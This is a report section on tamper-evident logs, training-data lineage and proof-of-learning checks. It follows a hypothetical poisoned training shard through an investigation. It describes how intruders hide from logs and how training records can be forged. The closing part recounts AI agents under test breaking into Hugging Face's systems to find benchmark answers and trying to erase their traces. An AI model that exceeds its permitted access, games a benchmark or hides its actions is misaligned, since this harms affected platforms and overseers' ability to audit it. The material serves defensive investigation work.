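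The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses an intruder might control. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting roots need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness never does that, so the intruder must control at least one witness. If readers require four signatures, the conflicting roots need eight, and the intruder must control at least three witnesses, but the log then stops working for its readers whenever two witnesses are offline.

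A witness sees only roots and proofs, so a lab could ask a university, a customer or even a competitor to act as one without revealing what it trains on. The lab shouldn't use five machines under its own central administrator as witnesses, because an attacker who stole one account could control all five.

### AWS CloudTrail's digest files

The lab may already have a tamper-evident log through CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in a customer's account. CloudTrail writes its log files to an S3 bucket. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service can also deliver an hourly digest file with the name and SHA-256 hash of every log file from the past hour. Each digest includes the hash and signature of the previous digest, so the digests form a chain.

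AWS signs the digests with a private key that customers never receive. An intruder with full control of the lab's account can therefore delete log files and digests but can't rewrite the chain and sign it again. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without activity, so investigators can tell an inactive hour from one whose records were deleted.

An investigator checks the logs by running `validate-logs`. The command starts with the newest digest in the chosen period, checks its signature and the hashes of the log files it lists, then works backwards. According to AWS, it detects changed or deleted log files and digests, and reports any period that it can't validate. Its final summary gives the period requested and the period for which it found results. Investigators should compare the two, because an intruder who deletes the most recent digests shortens the period with results.

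The command works only on files in their original location in S3, so a lab that sensibly copies its logs to a separate account has to write its own program to check the copies. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains how to do this with standard hash functions and signatures.

The digests exist only if validation is turned on for the log. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, it is on by default for logs created in the web console but takes an extra option on the command line. A lab that sets up its infrastructure with scripts could easily have left that option out.

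An intruder with permission to change the settings can also turn validation off on day 19 and on again on day 21. CloudTrail never creates digests for the log files it delivered in between, and the new chain starts with the fields for the previous digest left blank. Investigators can therefore see the gap, but they can't verify the log files from that period. If the intruder stops logging, CloudTrail delivers one last digest, which can cover events up to and including the request to stop, so the last verifiable entry may well show which account he used.

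A gap in the digest chain can come from a delivery error rather than an attack. A mistake in the bucket's access policy can block delivery, and CloudTrail may later deliver the missing digests out of order, which makes the chain look broken for a while. The command `get-trail-status` shows whether there was a delivery error and is worth running before raising an alarm.

The digests are in a bucket that the customer controls, so AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* suggests protecting them with MFA delete. A retention lock in a second account is stronger. Locking CloudTrail files also avoids most of the legal drawbacks of locking training data, because the files contain account names and network addresses but no web text.

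### Rekor and ledger databases

Sigstore records signatures in Rekor, a public Merkle-tree log. If the lab signs its model with Sigstore on day 61, Rekor receives the hash of the signed data, the signature and the certificate, but not the model. The signature file shipped with the model can include an inclusion proof, so a downloader can check offline that the entry is in the log.

The lab has to search Rekor regularly for entries under its own identities and compare them with its list of releases, because Rekor doesn't alert it when an intruder signs a model in its name. Entries made through a hijacked release job would look normal, as the signatures on TanStack's malicious packages did, so only the comparison with planned releases would expose them. Entries are also public and permanent, so a lab that doesn't want to reveal when it signs unreleased models might prefer to run a private copy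 of the software, though it would then need to find its own witnesses.

Ledger databases offer similar guarantees for ordinary tables. Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) kept a hash-chained journal of every change, and customers could request a digest of the journal and later check a record against it. Amazon ended support for QLDB on 31 July 2025 and recommended that customers move to Aurora PostgreSQL, which has no built-in equivalent. Microsoft's SQL databases still offer ledger tables and can store their digests in locked storage.

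The closure matters to anyone who must keep records for years, as the EU AI Act will require for some documents. A customer who moved only the tables' current contents could no longer prove that old records were genuine. A lab should therefore regularly export its log, including the hashes, proofs and signatures, in a format it can check without the vendor's help.

### Two systems built for AI work

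General-purpose logs record that an account wrote a file. Two projects from 2026 record events in the terms that AI developers use.

AuditWeave is a small Python library for tracing a conclusion back to its evidence. It has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision, and attestation, which is a human sign-off. Each event links to the earlier events it depends on, so a reviewer can follow the links from a decision back to the source documents. The log can store a document's SHA-256 hash instead of its text. The library puts all events into a single hash chain.

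Nakrani measured 22.42 microseconds to record an event, against 0.24 for adding a plain record to a list in memory. Though 93 times slower, this still allows about 44,600 events a second on one core, and a single step of AI work usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Recording one event per shard would take the example lab about a quarter of a second. Recording one for each of two billion documents would take about twelve and a half hours, which is tolerable before a month of training. In a separate scaling test, the time per event rose from 27 microseconds in a log of 100 events to 39 in a log of 100,000. Nakrani describes this as effectively constant, but it would be worth measuring again before logging billions of events.

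The paper also reports 2,000 tampering trials, divided equally between editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, and AuditWeave detected the tampering in every one. This shows that the code works as designed, which Nakrani says was the purpose, but it is little evidence of whether AuditWeave would detect tampering by a capable intruder. The trials didn't include rewriting the whole chain, which the paper acknowledges the library can't detect by itself. The paper doesn't say whether any of the 500 deletions removed the last event, a change that a hash chain alone can't reveal. Nakrani leaves sending the chain's head to an outside service for future work, so a lab that uses AuditWeave has to arrange that itself.

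The other project puts people's decisions in the same log as technical events. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that organisations often can't reconstruct who approved a model, on what conditions and with which data, because the answers are scattered over experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. Their prototype collects events in several ways:

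- An add-on for Hugging Face's training software records when training starts and ends, the settings, the results and each saved checkpoint.
- A function registers datasets, with their origin, version and number of rows.
- A component in the web server records requests to the finished model and its responses, mainly as hashes.
- A command-line tool lets managers record approvals, waivers of the usual rules, and attestations.

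The prototype writes all of these to one text file with a SHA-256 hash chain, and its checking function reports the position of the first mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements. AuditWeave does similar work for each event, and its figures suggest that they are probably right.

The paper says that replaying the hash chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but a chain that an intruder has cut short still replays without an error. The design supports signatures and anchoring the log to an outside service, either of which would strengthen it, but both are optional. The prototype's entries are hashed but not signed, so anyone who can write to the file could record an approval in a manager's name.

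The hash of a dataset's content is optional too, but leaving it out would be a serious mistake. Without it, the example lab's log would record only the version and number of rows of the dataset used in training, and both would probably be the same before and after the intruder changed the shard.

The design does help when several organisations build a model together. A data supplier can publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the file's hash, and keep the rest of the log private. The lab could then confirm which file the supplier delivered.

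### False and missing entries

These systems protect an entry once it is in the log, but they cannot show that the entry was true. Nakrani states honest recording as an assumption, and Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can insert garbage. If the intruder on day 20 used a stolen key belonging to the training job, the entry "training job overwrites the shard" names the correct account but is still misleading, even though the hashes match, the inclusion proof is valid, and honest witnesses will have signed the root. An engineer who deliberately poisons a shard can likewise describe the change as "typing errors corrected".

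The systems also can't show that every event was logged. Numbering the entries reveals a missing event only if it was once given a number. If the lab's data-processing tool logs each shard it changes, but the intruder uploads his version straight to the bucket, the tool's log will have no entry for the change and no gap in its numbering. Even a storage provider's own log may omit such writes, depending on its settings.

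A lab can find some missing entries by comparing the log with a record that the log's writer doesn't control, such as the version history of the lab's S3 bucket. If the bucket holds a version of a shard from day 20 and the tool's log has no matching entry, somebody changed the shard without using the tool. A short script can make this comparison for all 10,000 shards alongside the weekly hash check.

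## Records that link a model to its training data

A storage log can show that somebody overwrote a shard on day 20, but not which models trained on the new text. By day 75 the lab may have a dozen models to check, including small test models, the 70-billion-parameter model and the versions adapted for customers. To find out which are affected, it needs a lineage record for each one, listing the data, code and settings that produced the model.

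### What the record must contain

| Entry | What the lab can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the dataset manifest | Whether the job read the clean shard or the altered one |
| Code commit and library versions | How the scripts cleaned, split and shuffled the text |
| Settings, such as batch size and learning rate | How much text each training step used, and how far it moved the weights |
| Random seeds (the numbers from which software generates its random choices) | Which initial weights and which shuffle the run started with |
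| Order in which the job read the data | When the altered text entered the model |
| Hash of each checkpoint | Whether a checkpoint on disk is the one that the run saved |
| Hash of the parent model, if any | Which models inherited the fault from another model |

The manifest hash has to be computed from the files that the job read. Suppose the training script copies in the hash of the manifest that the lab signed on day 15, and nothing checks the shards against that manifest. The record then links the model to the clean shard, although the job read the altered one. Hashing each shard as the job loads it avoids this mistake and adds little overhead.

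With complete records, the lab can look up the altered shard's hash in the manifests of all its runs, then follow the parent entries to find every model built on an affected one. A version adapted for a customer on day 70 may be affected through its parent even if its own dataset contains no altered data. A test model from day 22 is unaffected, even though the lab trained it after the attack, because its sample of 500 shards leaves out the altered one.

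It is safer for a training job to log the order in which it reads the data than to record only the random seed. The same seed gives the same shuffle only while the shuffling code stays the same, so a library update can change the order. Long jobs also crash, and a restarted job may skip or repeat data. Even for two billion documents, at four bytes each, the log takes up only 8 GB.

### The altered shard on day 46

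Suppose the lab shuffles the 10,000 shards once and then reads each from beginning to end, and the altered shard is number 5,300 in the recorded order. Each training step uses a 40 MB batch of text, so one shard fills 25 batches and the whole run takes 250,000 steps.

The 5,299 shards before the altered one fill 132,475 batches, so the altered text is in steps 132,476 to 132,500. The run completes about 8,065 steps a day, so it reaches these steps on day 46, a little over 16 days after it starts, and finishes all 25 in less than five minutes. Any checkpoint saved before step 132,476 is free of the altered text, which will matter when the lab decides where to resume training.

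Many developers instead shuffle individual documents across the whole dataset, which would scatter the altered shard's 200,000 documents over the entire month. With 8,000 documents in a batch, about 55% of batches would contain at least one of these documents. The first would probably appear within a minute of the start, so the run would have no useful clean checkpoint. The manifest is identical in both cases, so the lab needs the reading order to tell which one applies.

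### Tracing individual documents

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that logs whether each individual example was used for training or testing, when the job used it, and with which version of the model. FG-Trac puts a Merkle root of the logs on a blockchain so that tampering can be detected.

FG-Trac also estimates how much one example contributed to the model's behaviour on another. For a training example a and a target b, the score is

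score(a → b) = Σ ∇ℓ(θ, a) · ∇ℓ(θ, b)

where the sum runs over a selection of checkpoints and θ stands for the weights at each one. The loss ℓ measures the model's error on an example, and its gradient ∇ℓ lists how that error changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that reduces the error on a also reduces the error on b, and the score goes up. In a test with photographs, one picture of a deer scored between 8.85 and 12.14 on other deer, and about −1.6 on frogs, cats and horses.

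Chen and colleagues tried the system on a standard set of small photographs and on two collections of brain scans:

| Dataset | Examples | Time per pass without logging | Time per pass with logging | Size of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1,199 MB |
| ABIDE (brain scans) | 871 | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1,072 MB |
| ADHD-200 (brain scans) | 582 | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 479 MB |

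Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers could recover the history of all 60,000 photographs from the logs alone, and the recomputed Merkle roots matched those on the blockchain. Nobody had tampered with these logs, so the match shows little more than that the software works. Chen and colleagues state that FG-Trac does not protect against an operator who deliberately bypasses the logging. It also replaces each person's identifier with a plain SHA-256 hash, which someone could reverse by guessing identifiers.

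The photograph logs take about 200 bytes per picture per pass. At that rate, one pass over 10 terabytes of text, or about two billion documents, would produce 400 GB of logs, which is manageable, although the brain-scan logs were far larger per person. Scoring is more demanding because computing a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it again. Scoring the whole dataset at ten checkpoints would therefore take roughly as much computation as ten more training runs, while scoring only the 200,000 documents in the altered shard would take about five minutes per checkpoint. A sensible lab would log the reading order for everything and compute scores only for data it already suspects.

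### Signed declarations for datasets and models

A lineage record that stays inside the lab doesn't help a customer who has only the finished model. Software companies deal with a similar problem by publishing a bill of materials, a list of a program's components. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to AI with a "Trusted AI Bill of Materials". Each dataset, piece of code, configuration file and set of weights gets a signed declaration that contains its hash. The declarations refer to one another, so a customer can trace the deployed system back through the weights to the training data.

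TAIBOM also links each piece of training code to known vulnerabilities in the libraries it uses. When somebody discovers a flaw in a library, the lab can find every model it trained with that library. The same search would find every model trained on the altered shard.

Safronov and colleagues support their claims for TAIBOM with a comparison on paper, not a measured experiment. They compare it with model cards (descriptions that developers write for their models) and with SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for bills of materials, on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering with a system, and tracing vulnerabilities. TAIBOM comes out ahead on all four, but the comparison seems a little ungenerous. The summary table lists CycloneDX as having no tamper detection for datasets, although they acknowledge in the text that it supports hash checks. TAIBOM's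 own defence against poisoning also consists of comparing hashes, so it can't detect poisoned data that was there from the start.

The most important thing the example lab would lack is a way to withdraw a declaration. On day 75 it has to warn everyone who relies on the altered dataset or on a model descended from it, but Safronov and colleagues leave the procedure for this to future work. They also worry about the effort of signing petabytes of data and suggest covering only a sample. Sampling looks like a poor choice, because a signature that covers 1% of the shards would miss a single altered shard 99 times out of 100, and a hundred machines that each hash one gigabyte a second can hash a petabyte in under three hours.

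### What teams log in practice

Little is known about how many teams could trace a shard to a model. The nearest evidence is indirect. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 GitHub projects whose code or discussions showed some concern for principles such as privacy and fairness. Their developers were probably more conscientious than average, yet they did not log the measurements that an auditor of those principles would want, though logging a model's performance is common. A survey of practitioners supported this finding, but only 22 people replied, a response rate of 0.8%.

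The study did not look at data lineage, but it fits the suspicion that teams log what helps them improve a model and neglect what others would need to check it. Some teams do much better. For example, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the exact order in which its Pythia models received their training data, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

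### Re-running parts of the training

A lineage record can be complete, signed and logged, and still be false. An intruder who controls the training job can train on tampered data and write the clean manifest's hash into the record. A contractor might skip some of the training that a lab paid for, or a lab might hide a dataset from a regulator.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that an outside verifier repeat parts of the run. They had two uses in mind: settling disputes over who trained a model, and checking the work of untrusted machines that share a training job. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, the position in the dataset of every example used in each step, and hashes of those examples. The verifier then does the following:

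1. Check that the initial weights look random. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. For each pass over the data, pick the pairs of neighbouring checkpoints between which the weights changed most.
3. Load the earlier checkpoint of each pair and repeat the recorded steps on the recorded data.
4. Accept the record if every result falls within a set distance of the later checkpoint.

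The verifier has to allow some distance because repeating a computation on AI hardware seldom gives exactly the same answer. Chips round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of additions. For example, a chip that keeps about seven digits computes 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 as 1 if it works from left to right, but as 0 if it combines the last two terms first, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A training step adds up millions of numbers on thousands of small processors, which finish in a slightly different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny, but every later step builds on them.

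Jia and colleagues measured how much a small image classifier changes when its training is repeated. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run, with the same initial weights and the same data order, gave an error of 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Software settings that enforce a fixed order of operations reduced the error to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. On a larger network they didn't reduce the error. A verifier therefore has to repeat training in short segments, starting each from a saved checkpoint so that errors can't build up.

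### Forged records and the order of the data

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as honest training, because it is so hard to run training backwards from the finished weights, but later attackers found easier ways. Choi and colleagues describe forgers who choose initial weights that look random but are close to the finished model's, and others who add slight noise to the training examples so that each step moves the weights where the forger wants them. A forger can also join checkpoints from two different runs, or invent checkpoints by averaging real ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that such false proofs can take little work to make, and lists resistance to forgery among the unsolved problems, along with making the method practical for very large models.

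Choi and colleagues make forgery harder by taking the choice of initial weights and reading order away from the trainer. Software generates both from a seed that depends on the whole dataset:

seed = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₙ) || r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the n items in the dataset, H and || have the same meaning as in a hash chain, and r is a short number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different training order. A forger therefore can't tailor a document to the model's weights at the point where training uses it, because editing the document moves it to a different point in the run. The scheme would also stop an insider at the example lab from putting the clean shard's hash into the record after training, because the clean dataset has a different seed and its order would not match the checkpoints.

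To check whether the model was trained on documents in the recorded order, the verifier relies on the fact that a model predicts text better just after training on it. For each sampled document, the verifier subtracts the model's loss on the document from its average loss on text that the trainer held back from training. This difference should jump between the checkpoints just before and after the document's recorded position, then fade. If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on Pythia models with up to a billion. The tests detected separate runs joined together, invented checkpoints and runs that had skipped some of the declared data.

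Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, since a verifier can't test for documents nobody has mentioned. Re-running a segment revealed added computer code when it made up 5% of the segment's data, and added ordinary web text when it made up 50%. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would be missed, and that the method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. If the example lab saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the altered shard makes up 2.5% of one segment, half the smallest share they tested.

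The researchers tested each attack separately, so a combination might get through. The verifier needs access to the data, weights and code, and to hardware that can repeat a segment of training. The seed also requires the dataset to exist before training starts, so the method can't be used for reinforcement learning, where the model's output becomes training data.

### SciCheck

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) adapt proof-of-learning for scientists who check one another's models. The trainer can experiment freely but, before a run meant to count, posts a blueprint to a tamper-evident ledger. The blueprint fixes the data, model design, settings and procedure. After each pass over the data, the trainer adds the checkpoints' Merkle root to the ledger, which fixes the checkpoints. The verifier then re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training run instead of those with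 the largest changes. A forger who knows that only the largest changes are checked can keep the false ones small, but can't prepare for a random draw made after the checkpoints are fixed.

After the draw, the trainer can delete the other checkpoints from that pass, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the tests. The example lab would save less because it reads its data only once, so a single pass is the whole run. Its 250 checkpoints of 140 GB each would take up 35 TB, plus the other state that a re-run needs. To get a similar saving, it would have to post a root about once a day.

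SciCheck also has a statistical judge, a program that compares measurements from every training step with those from a reference run by the verifier. The tests covered three small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, that classified particle-physics data, told cats from dogs, or reproduced handwritten digits. The main experiment had 405 honest runs and 1,215 dishonest ones, in which the trainer reversed the direction of some weight updates, corrupted some of the training examples, or skipped the last part of the training and made up the record.

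SciCheck rejected every run with reversed updates or corrupted examples. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs on the cat-and-dog network and none on the other two. Runs with made-up parts sometimes passed. If a share s of the run is fabricated and the verifier draws k segments, the chance that every draw lands on genuine training is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With ten segments, the results were close to this:

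| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The verifier needs to re-run 29 segments to catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated. This is quick, since re-running ten took less than 1.5 seconds. But the whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the statistical judge needs a reference run. The judge adds little, because the re-runs alone did as well as the full system on two networks and slightly better on the third. It also could not distinguish fabricated statistics from real ones. It may still be useful when nobody has kept checkpoints.

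Hardware noise made verification less reliable even at this size. Nguyen and colleagues set the permitted error by re-running segments of the verifier's own model, and measured it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. On the cat-and-dog network, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the run. One segment with 15 of its 50 steps missing passed because its error of 0.58 was under a limit of 0.65.

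Nguyen and colleagues also did not build the ledger or test the scheme against forgers who design their records to survive re-running. The protocol does not yet require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last segment to end at the submitted model, so a trainer could prove one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the hashes at these points would fix this.

If the example lab's blueprint lists the altered shard's hash, every segment re-runs correctly and SciCheck accepts the model, because the lab trained on exactly the data it declared. In the tests, SciCheck caught corrupted examples only because the verifier had the uncorrupted ones.

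If the blueprint lists the clean shard, one segment out of 250 is wrong, and rerunning ten random segments has a 4% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 238 segments, which is nearly a full retraining. A lab that already suspects the shard can use the reading order to find which 1,000 steps to repeat. Repeating them takes about three hours on the original machines for each version of the shard, and the version whose result is closer to the saved checkpoint is probably the one used in training. Nobody has shown that the effect of 25 altered batches could be distinguished from hardware noise in a model 140,000 times the size of the largest one in SciCheck's tests.

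## What the records can show in an investigation

On day 75, the example lab has a model that behaves oddly, 10,000 shards, and whatever versions and logs it has kept. Re-running part of a training job can test a suspicion about one shard, but the lab has no particular shard to suspect. Investigators must trace the odd behavior back to the write that caused it, then find out what else the same intruder accessed.

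### Finding the first bad write

The usual framework for this work is NIST's SP 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. In it, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that an investigation should establish the sequence of events, the systems and files involved, the root cause, and the extent of the damage. They don't prescribe steps, because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations for one document to cover.

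When training data has been tampered with, the lab should first stop anything that destroys evidence. It should suspend the expiry rules, place legal holds on the shards' old versions and on the log files, and copy the logs to an account the intruder can't reach. Nelson and colleagues recommend that investigators also record their own actions and protect those notes, so whoever copies a log file should write down its hash, the time and their name. Nelson and colleagues also warn that watching an intruder to gather more evidence gives the intruder time to do more damage. In the example, the change is already 55 days old, so the lab gains little by waiting and should revoke each suspect key as soon as it has copied the logs.

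Investigators next look for the first bad write. They compare the current shards with the manifest from day 15 and find about a thousand mismatches, because engineers have rewritten 5% of the shards each month. They set aside the mismatches that recorded changes explain. For each remaining shard, they compare neighbouring versions to find the earliest one with the unexplained text, because the newest version might lead them only to the engineer who made honest corrections on day 25. If recorded changes explain every mismatch, investigators have to read those changes as well, since an insider can file a change request like anyone else.

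S3 records when it stored each version even if the lab never turned on logging, so the version list alone dates the write to 14:05 on day 20. To learn which of the lab's people or programs made the write, investigators also need the log entry, which in CloudTrail includes the role or user, the access key's ID, the network address and the software that sent the request. Here the entry names the training job. But training didn't begin until day 30, and the request came from an address outside the lab's cluster, so somebody had probably stolen the job's key.

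The investigators then search every log for that key, not just the log for the shards' bucket. If the key was first used from the strange address on day 17, the incident began three days earlier than they thought, and everything the key could write to since then is suspect, including the tokenizer and the configuration. Any file the key could read matters too, because it may contain other keys that the investigators must also search for. Nelson and colleagues caution that a superficial search at this stage can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems nobody is watching.

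After that, the investigators compare the hashes of all these files with a copy that the intruder could not have changed. Nelson and colleagues recommend also checking backups before restoring from them. Finally, the investigators write down what the records can't show. For instance, the lab may be able to show that its final weights are intact, but not whether anybody downloaded them.

### Gaps in the logs

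With default settings, the logs probably wouldn't contain an entry for the altered shard. CloudTrail automatically records administrative operations, such as a change to a bucket's settings, but records reads and writes of objects only if the customer turns on "data events". Google Cloud leaves most of its data-access logs off by default, and Azure records operations on individual blobs only after the customer chooses where to send the records.

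Providers leave these logs off because busy buckets generate so many entries, but logging reads of training shards costs very little. If each of the 250,000 training steps reads its batch with one request, and the provider charges, for example, ten cents per 100,000 entries, logging the whole run costs 25 cents.

Log entries also expire. CloudTrail's built-in event history goes back 90 days, but it leaves out reads and writes of objects. Google keeps data-access entries for 30 days by default, so the entry for the altered shard would be gone by day 50. Logs take up little space compared with training data, so a lab can easily afford to keep them for a year.

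New log entries take time to arrive. CloudTrail usually delivers them within about five minutes but doesn't guarantee this. S3 server access logs can take hours, and AWS delivers them only on a best-effort basis, so some entries may never arrive. A search at 14:07 for a write made at 14:05 may therefore find nothing, so investigators following a live attack should repeat each search later.

Shared credentials make log entries harder to interpret. If three engineers and five scripts use the same key, the log shows which key was used but not which of the eight used it. Giving each job its own role avoids this.

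When two machines' clocks disagree, their logs can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the intruder logs in through an engineer's laptop at 14:02 and replaces the shard at 14:05. If the laptop's clock is five minutes fast, its log puts the login at 14:07, after the storage log's 14:05 entry for the write. Investigators can measure the difference between the clocks by comparing the timestamps of an event that both machines recorded.

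An intruder may also interfere with the logging itself. Turning it off leaves an obvious gap, so a careful intruder would instead change CloudTrail's filter to exclude the shards' bucket from data events. CloudTrail then keeps logging other events, and its digest chain stays unbroken, but it no longer records writes to the shards. It does record the filter change as an administrative operation, so investigators should look for such changes before drawing any conclusion from a missing entry.

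### No entry and no change

Suppose the investigators search the log for writes to the tokenizer and find none. How much this tells them depends on p, the chance that the log would have recorded such a write if somebody had made one:

odds of a change after the search = odds before the search × (1 − p)

If investigators began with even odds that a change had occurred, and the log had a probability p of 0.95 of recording one, finding no record lowers the odds of a change to 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%. If nobody had turned on data events, p is zero and the odds stay the same. The value of p should also reflect the chance of recording an intruder who is trying to avoid the log, which may be much lower than the chance of recording an ordinary engineer.

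A hash comparison is stronger because it examines the file itself. It can establish that the tokenizer is unchanged, under these conditions:

- Somebody computed the reference hash before the intruder's first access.
- The intruder could not have altered the reference hash afterwards.
- The investigators recompute the hash from the whole file, using a function such as SHA-256, on a machine the intruder never controlled.

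The manifest from day 15 meets the first condition if the intruder first used the key on day 17. If investigators later find that he was already inside on day 12, a match with that manifest is much weaker evidence, because he could have changed the tokenizer before the lab hashed it. To rule out tampering in a whole folder, investigators also have to check every file against the manifest and flag any that it doesn't list.

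A matching hash shows only that the file is the same now as when the earlier hash was recorded. An intruder could replace the tokenizer on day 29, let the training job load it, and put the original back on day 62. On day 75 the hashes would match, although the lab had trained its model with the altered file. The version history would show the swap unless the intruder had deleted the extra versions. The hashes that the job computed as it loaded its files would also show it. The lab therefore needs separate evidence for the state of a file today and its state during training.

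### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs the Hub. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. Many developers download models and datasets from the Hub, so they had good reason to ask whether the agents had altered any.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July and reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The exact count in Hugging Face's companion replay is 17,613.

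Much of this reconstruction depends on the attacker's own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents had used a machine outside Hugging Face as their base. While cutting the agents off, staff retrieved some of their logs from that machine, then matched the commands in them with the platform's own logs.

Without the outside logs, the timeline would have few early entries. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* date 4,914 of the actions to 9 and 10 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the entry into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so the company's own servers could have recorded few of the earlier actions.

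An intruder's log can be unreliable evidence because the intruder can add false entries or delete true ones. Comparing it with Hugging Face's logs helps detect false entries, since a real command should have left a matching entry there, but it can't recover deleted ones. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation dated 25 September 2026 and based on public information, reports that the agents tried to remove traces of their work. The 17,613 actions are therefore a minimum. The investigation also describes many kinds of behaviour that nobody had reported before.

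*Dead drops in public*, a security vendor's article in SC Media, provides a partial cross-check. The vendor's monitoring service had catalogued 544 objects that the agents stored in two public repositories, and had retrieved 510 of them. The service recorded the upload times itself, so they don't depend on Hugging Face's clocks or the agents' logs, but they cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign.

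Investigators also have to be able to read the logs. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff recovered after reproducing the encoding. A company that stopped after the simple scan might have left the rest in use.

Hugging Face used AI models to sort through the logs and says this took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because the material looked like an attack, so staff ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Because a model can misread a log, investigators should cite the raw entries behind each conclusion.

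### Signals that nobody connected in time

Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the attack while it was happening. According to the company's first report, correlating these signals revealed the intrusion. But noze's summary of the second report says this correlation was missing. Several tools produced signals, but the alert didn't get the priority it needed and nobody had a complete view of the attack during it. Both accounts can be true if staff connected the signals only near the end.

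The timing fits that interpretation. The agents entered production on a Saturday, carried out 7,677 actions that day (44% of the total), and kept their access until Monday. Hugging Face's listed improvements include alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The number of actions also made the attack harder to see. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed, and skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. Nelson and colleagues recommend sending logs continuously to a few servers, where software can connect events from different sources. The example lab needs only a simple rule of this kind, which should raise an alarm whenever the training job's key writes to a shard while no training job is running.

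Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs who was responsible, and on 16 July it still didn't know which model had driven the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI later confirmed in a technical report that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. An operator's admission, backed by its own records, is much better evidence of who acted than a network address in the victim's logs.

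### The basis for Hugging Face's findings

| Finding | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the published packages and container images | Their hashes match the expected ones | The agents might have been able to change the expected hashes |
| Nobody made unauthorised changes to the source code | A review of commits, branches and automated workflows | A malicious change might look like an employee's work |
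| The agents read an internal database but didn't write to it | Records from the machines that staff examined | Writes might have come through other machines |
| The agents didn't copy the database in bulk | Network flow logs | Small amounts of data might have left |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted applications) were unaffected | Staff found no evidence of tampering | A change might have left no trace in the records they reviewed |

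The finding on packages and images is the strongest, because it comes from comparing the files themselves. Its reliability still depends on where Hugging Face kept the expected hashes, since the agents had administrator rights in several internal clusters. The finding on source code is also fairly strong. The agents obtained write access, but Git's commit hashes make it hard to rewrite old code unnoticed when engineers have their own copies.

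Network flow logs show which machines exchanged data and how much, but not what the data was. They can rule out the copying of a large database, but not the loss of a few passwords. Dubach reports that a single secret object the agents accessed contained 136 keys, which would all fit in one short message.

The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. This finding mattered most to the Hub's users, but it has the least explicit support. The first report states it without further detail, and noze's summary of the second report mentions matching hashes only for packages and images. The finding is probably right, but that judgment rests on the agents' motive. They were looking for benchmark solutions and had no obvious reason to alter anyone's model.

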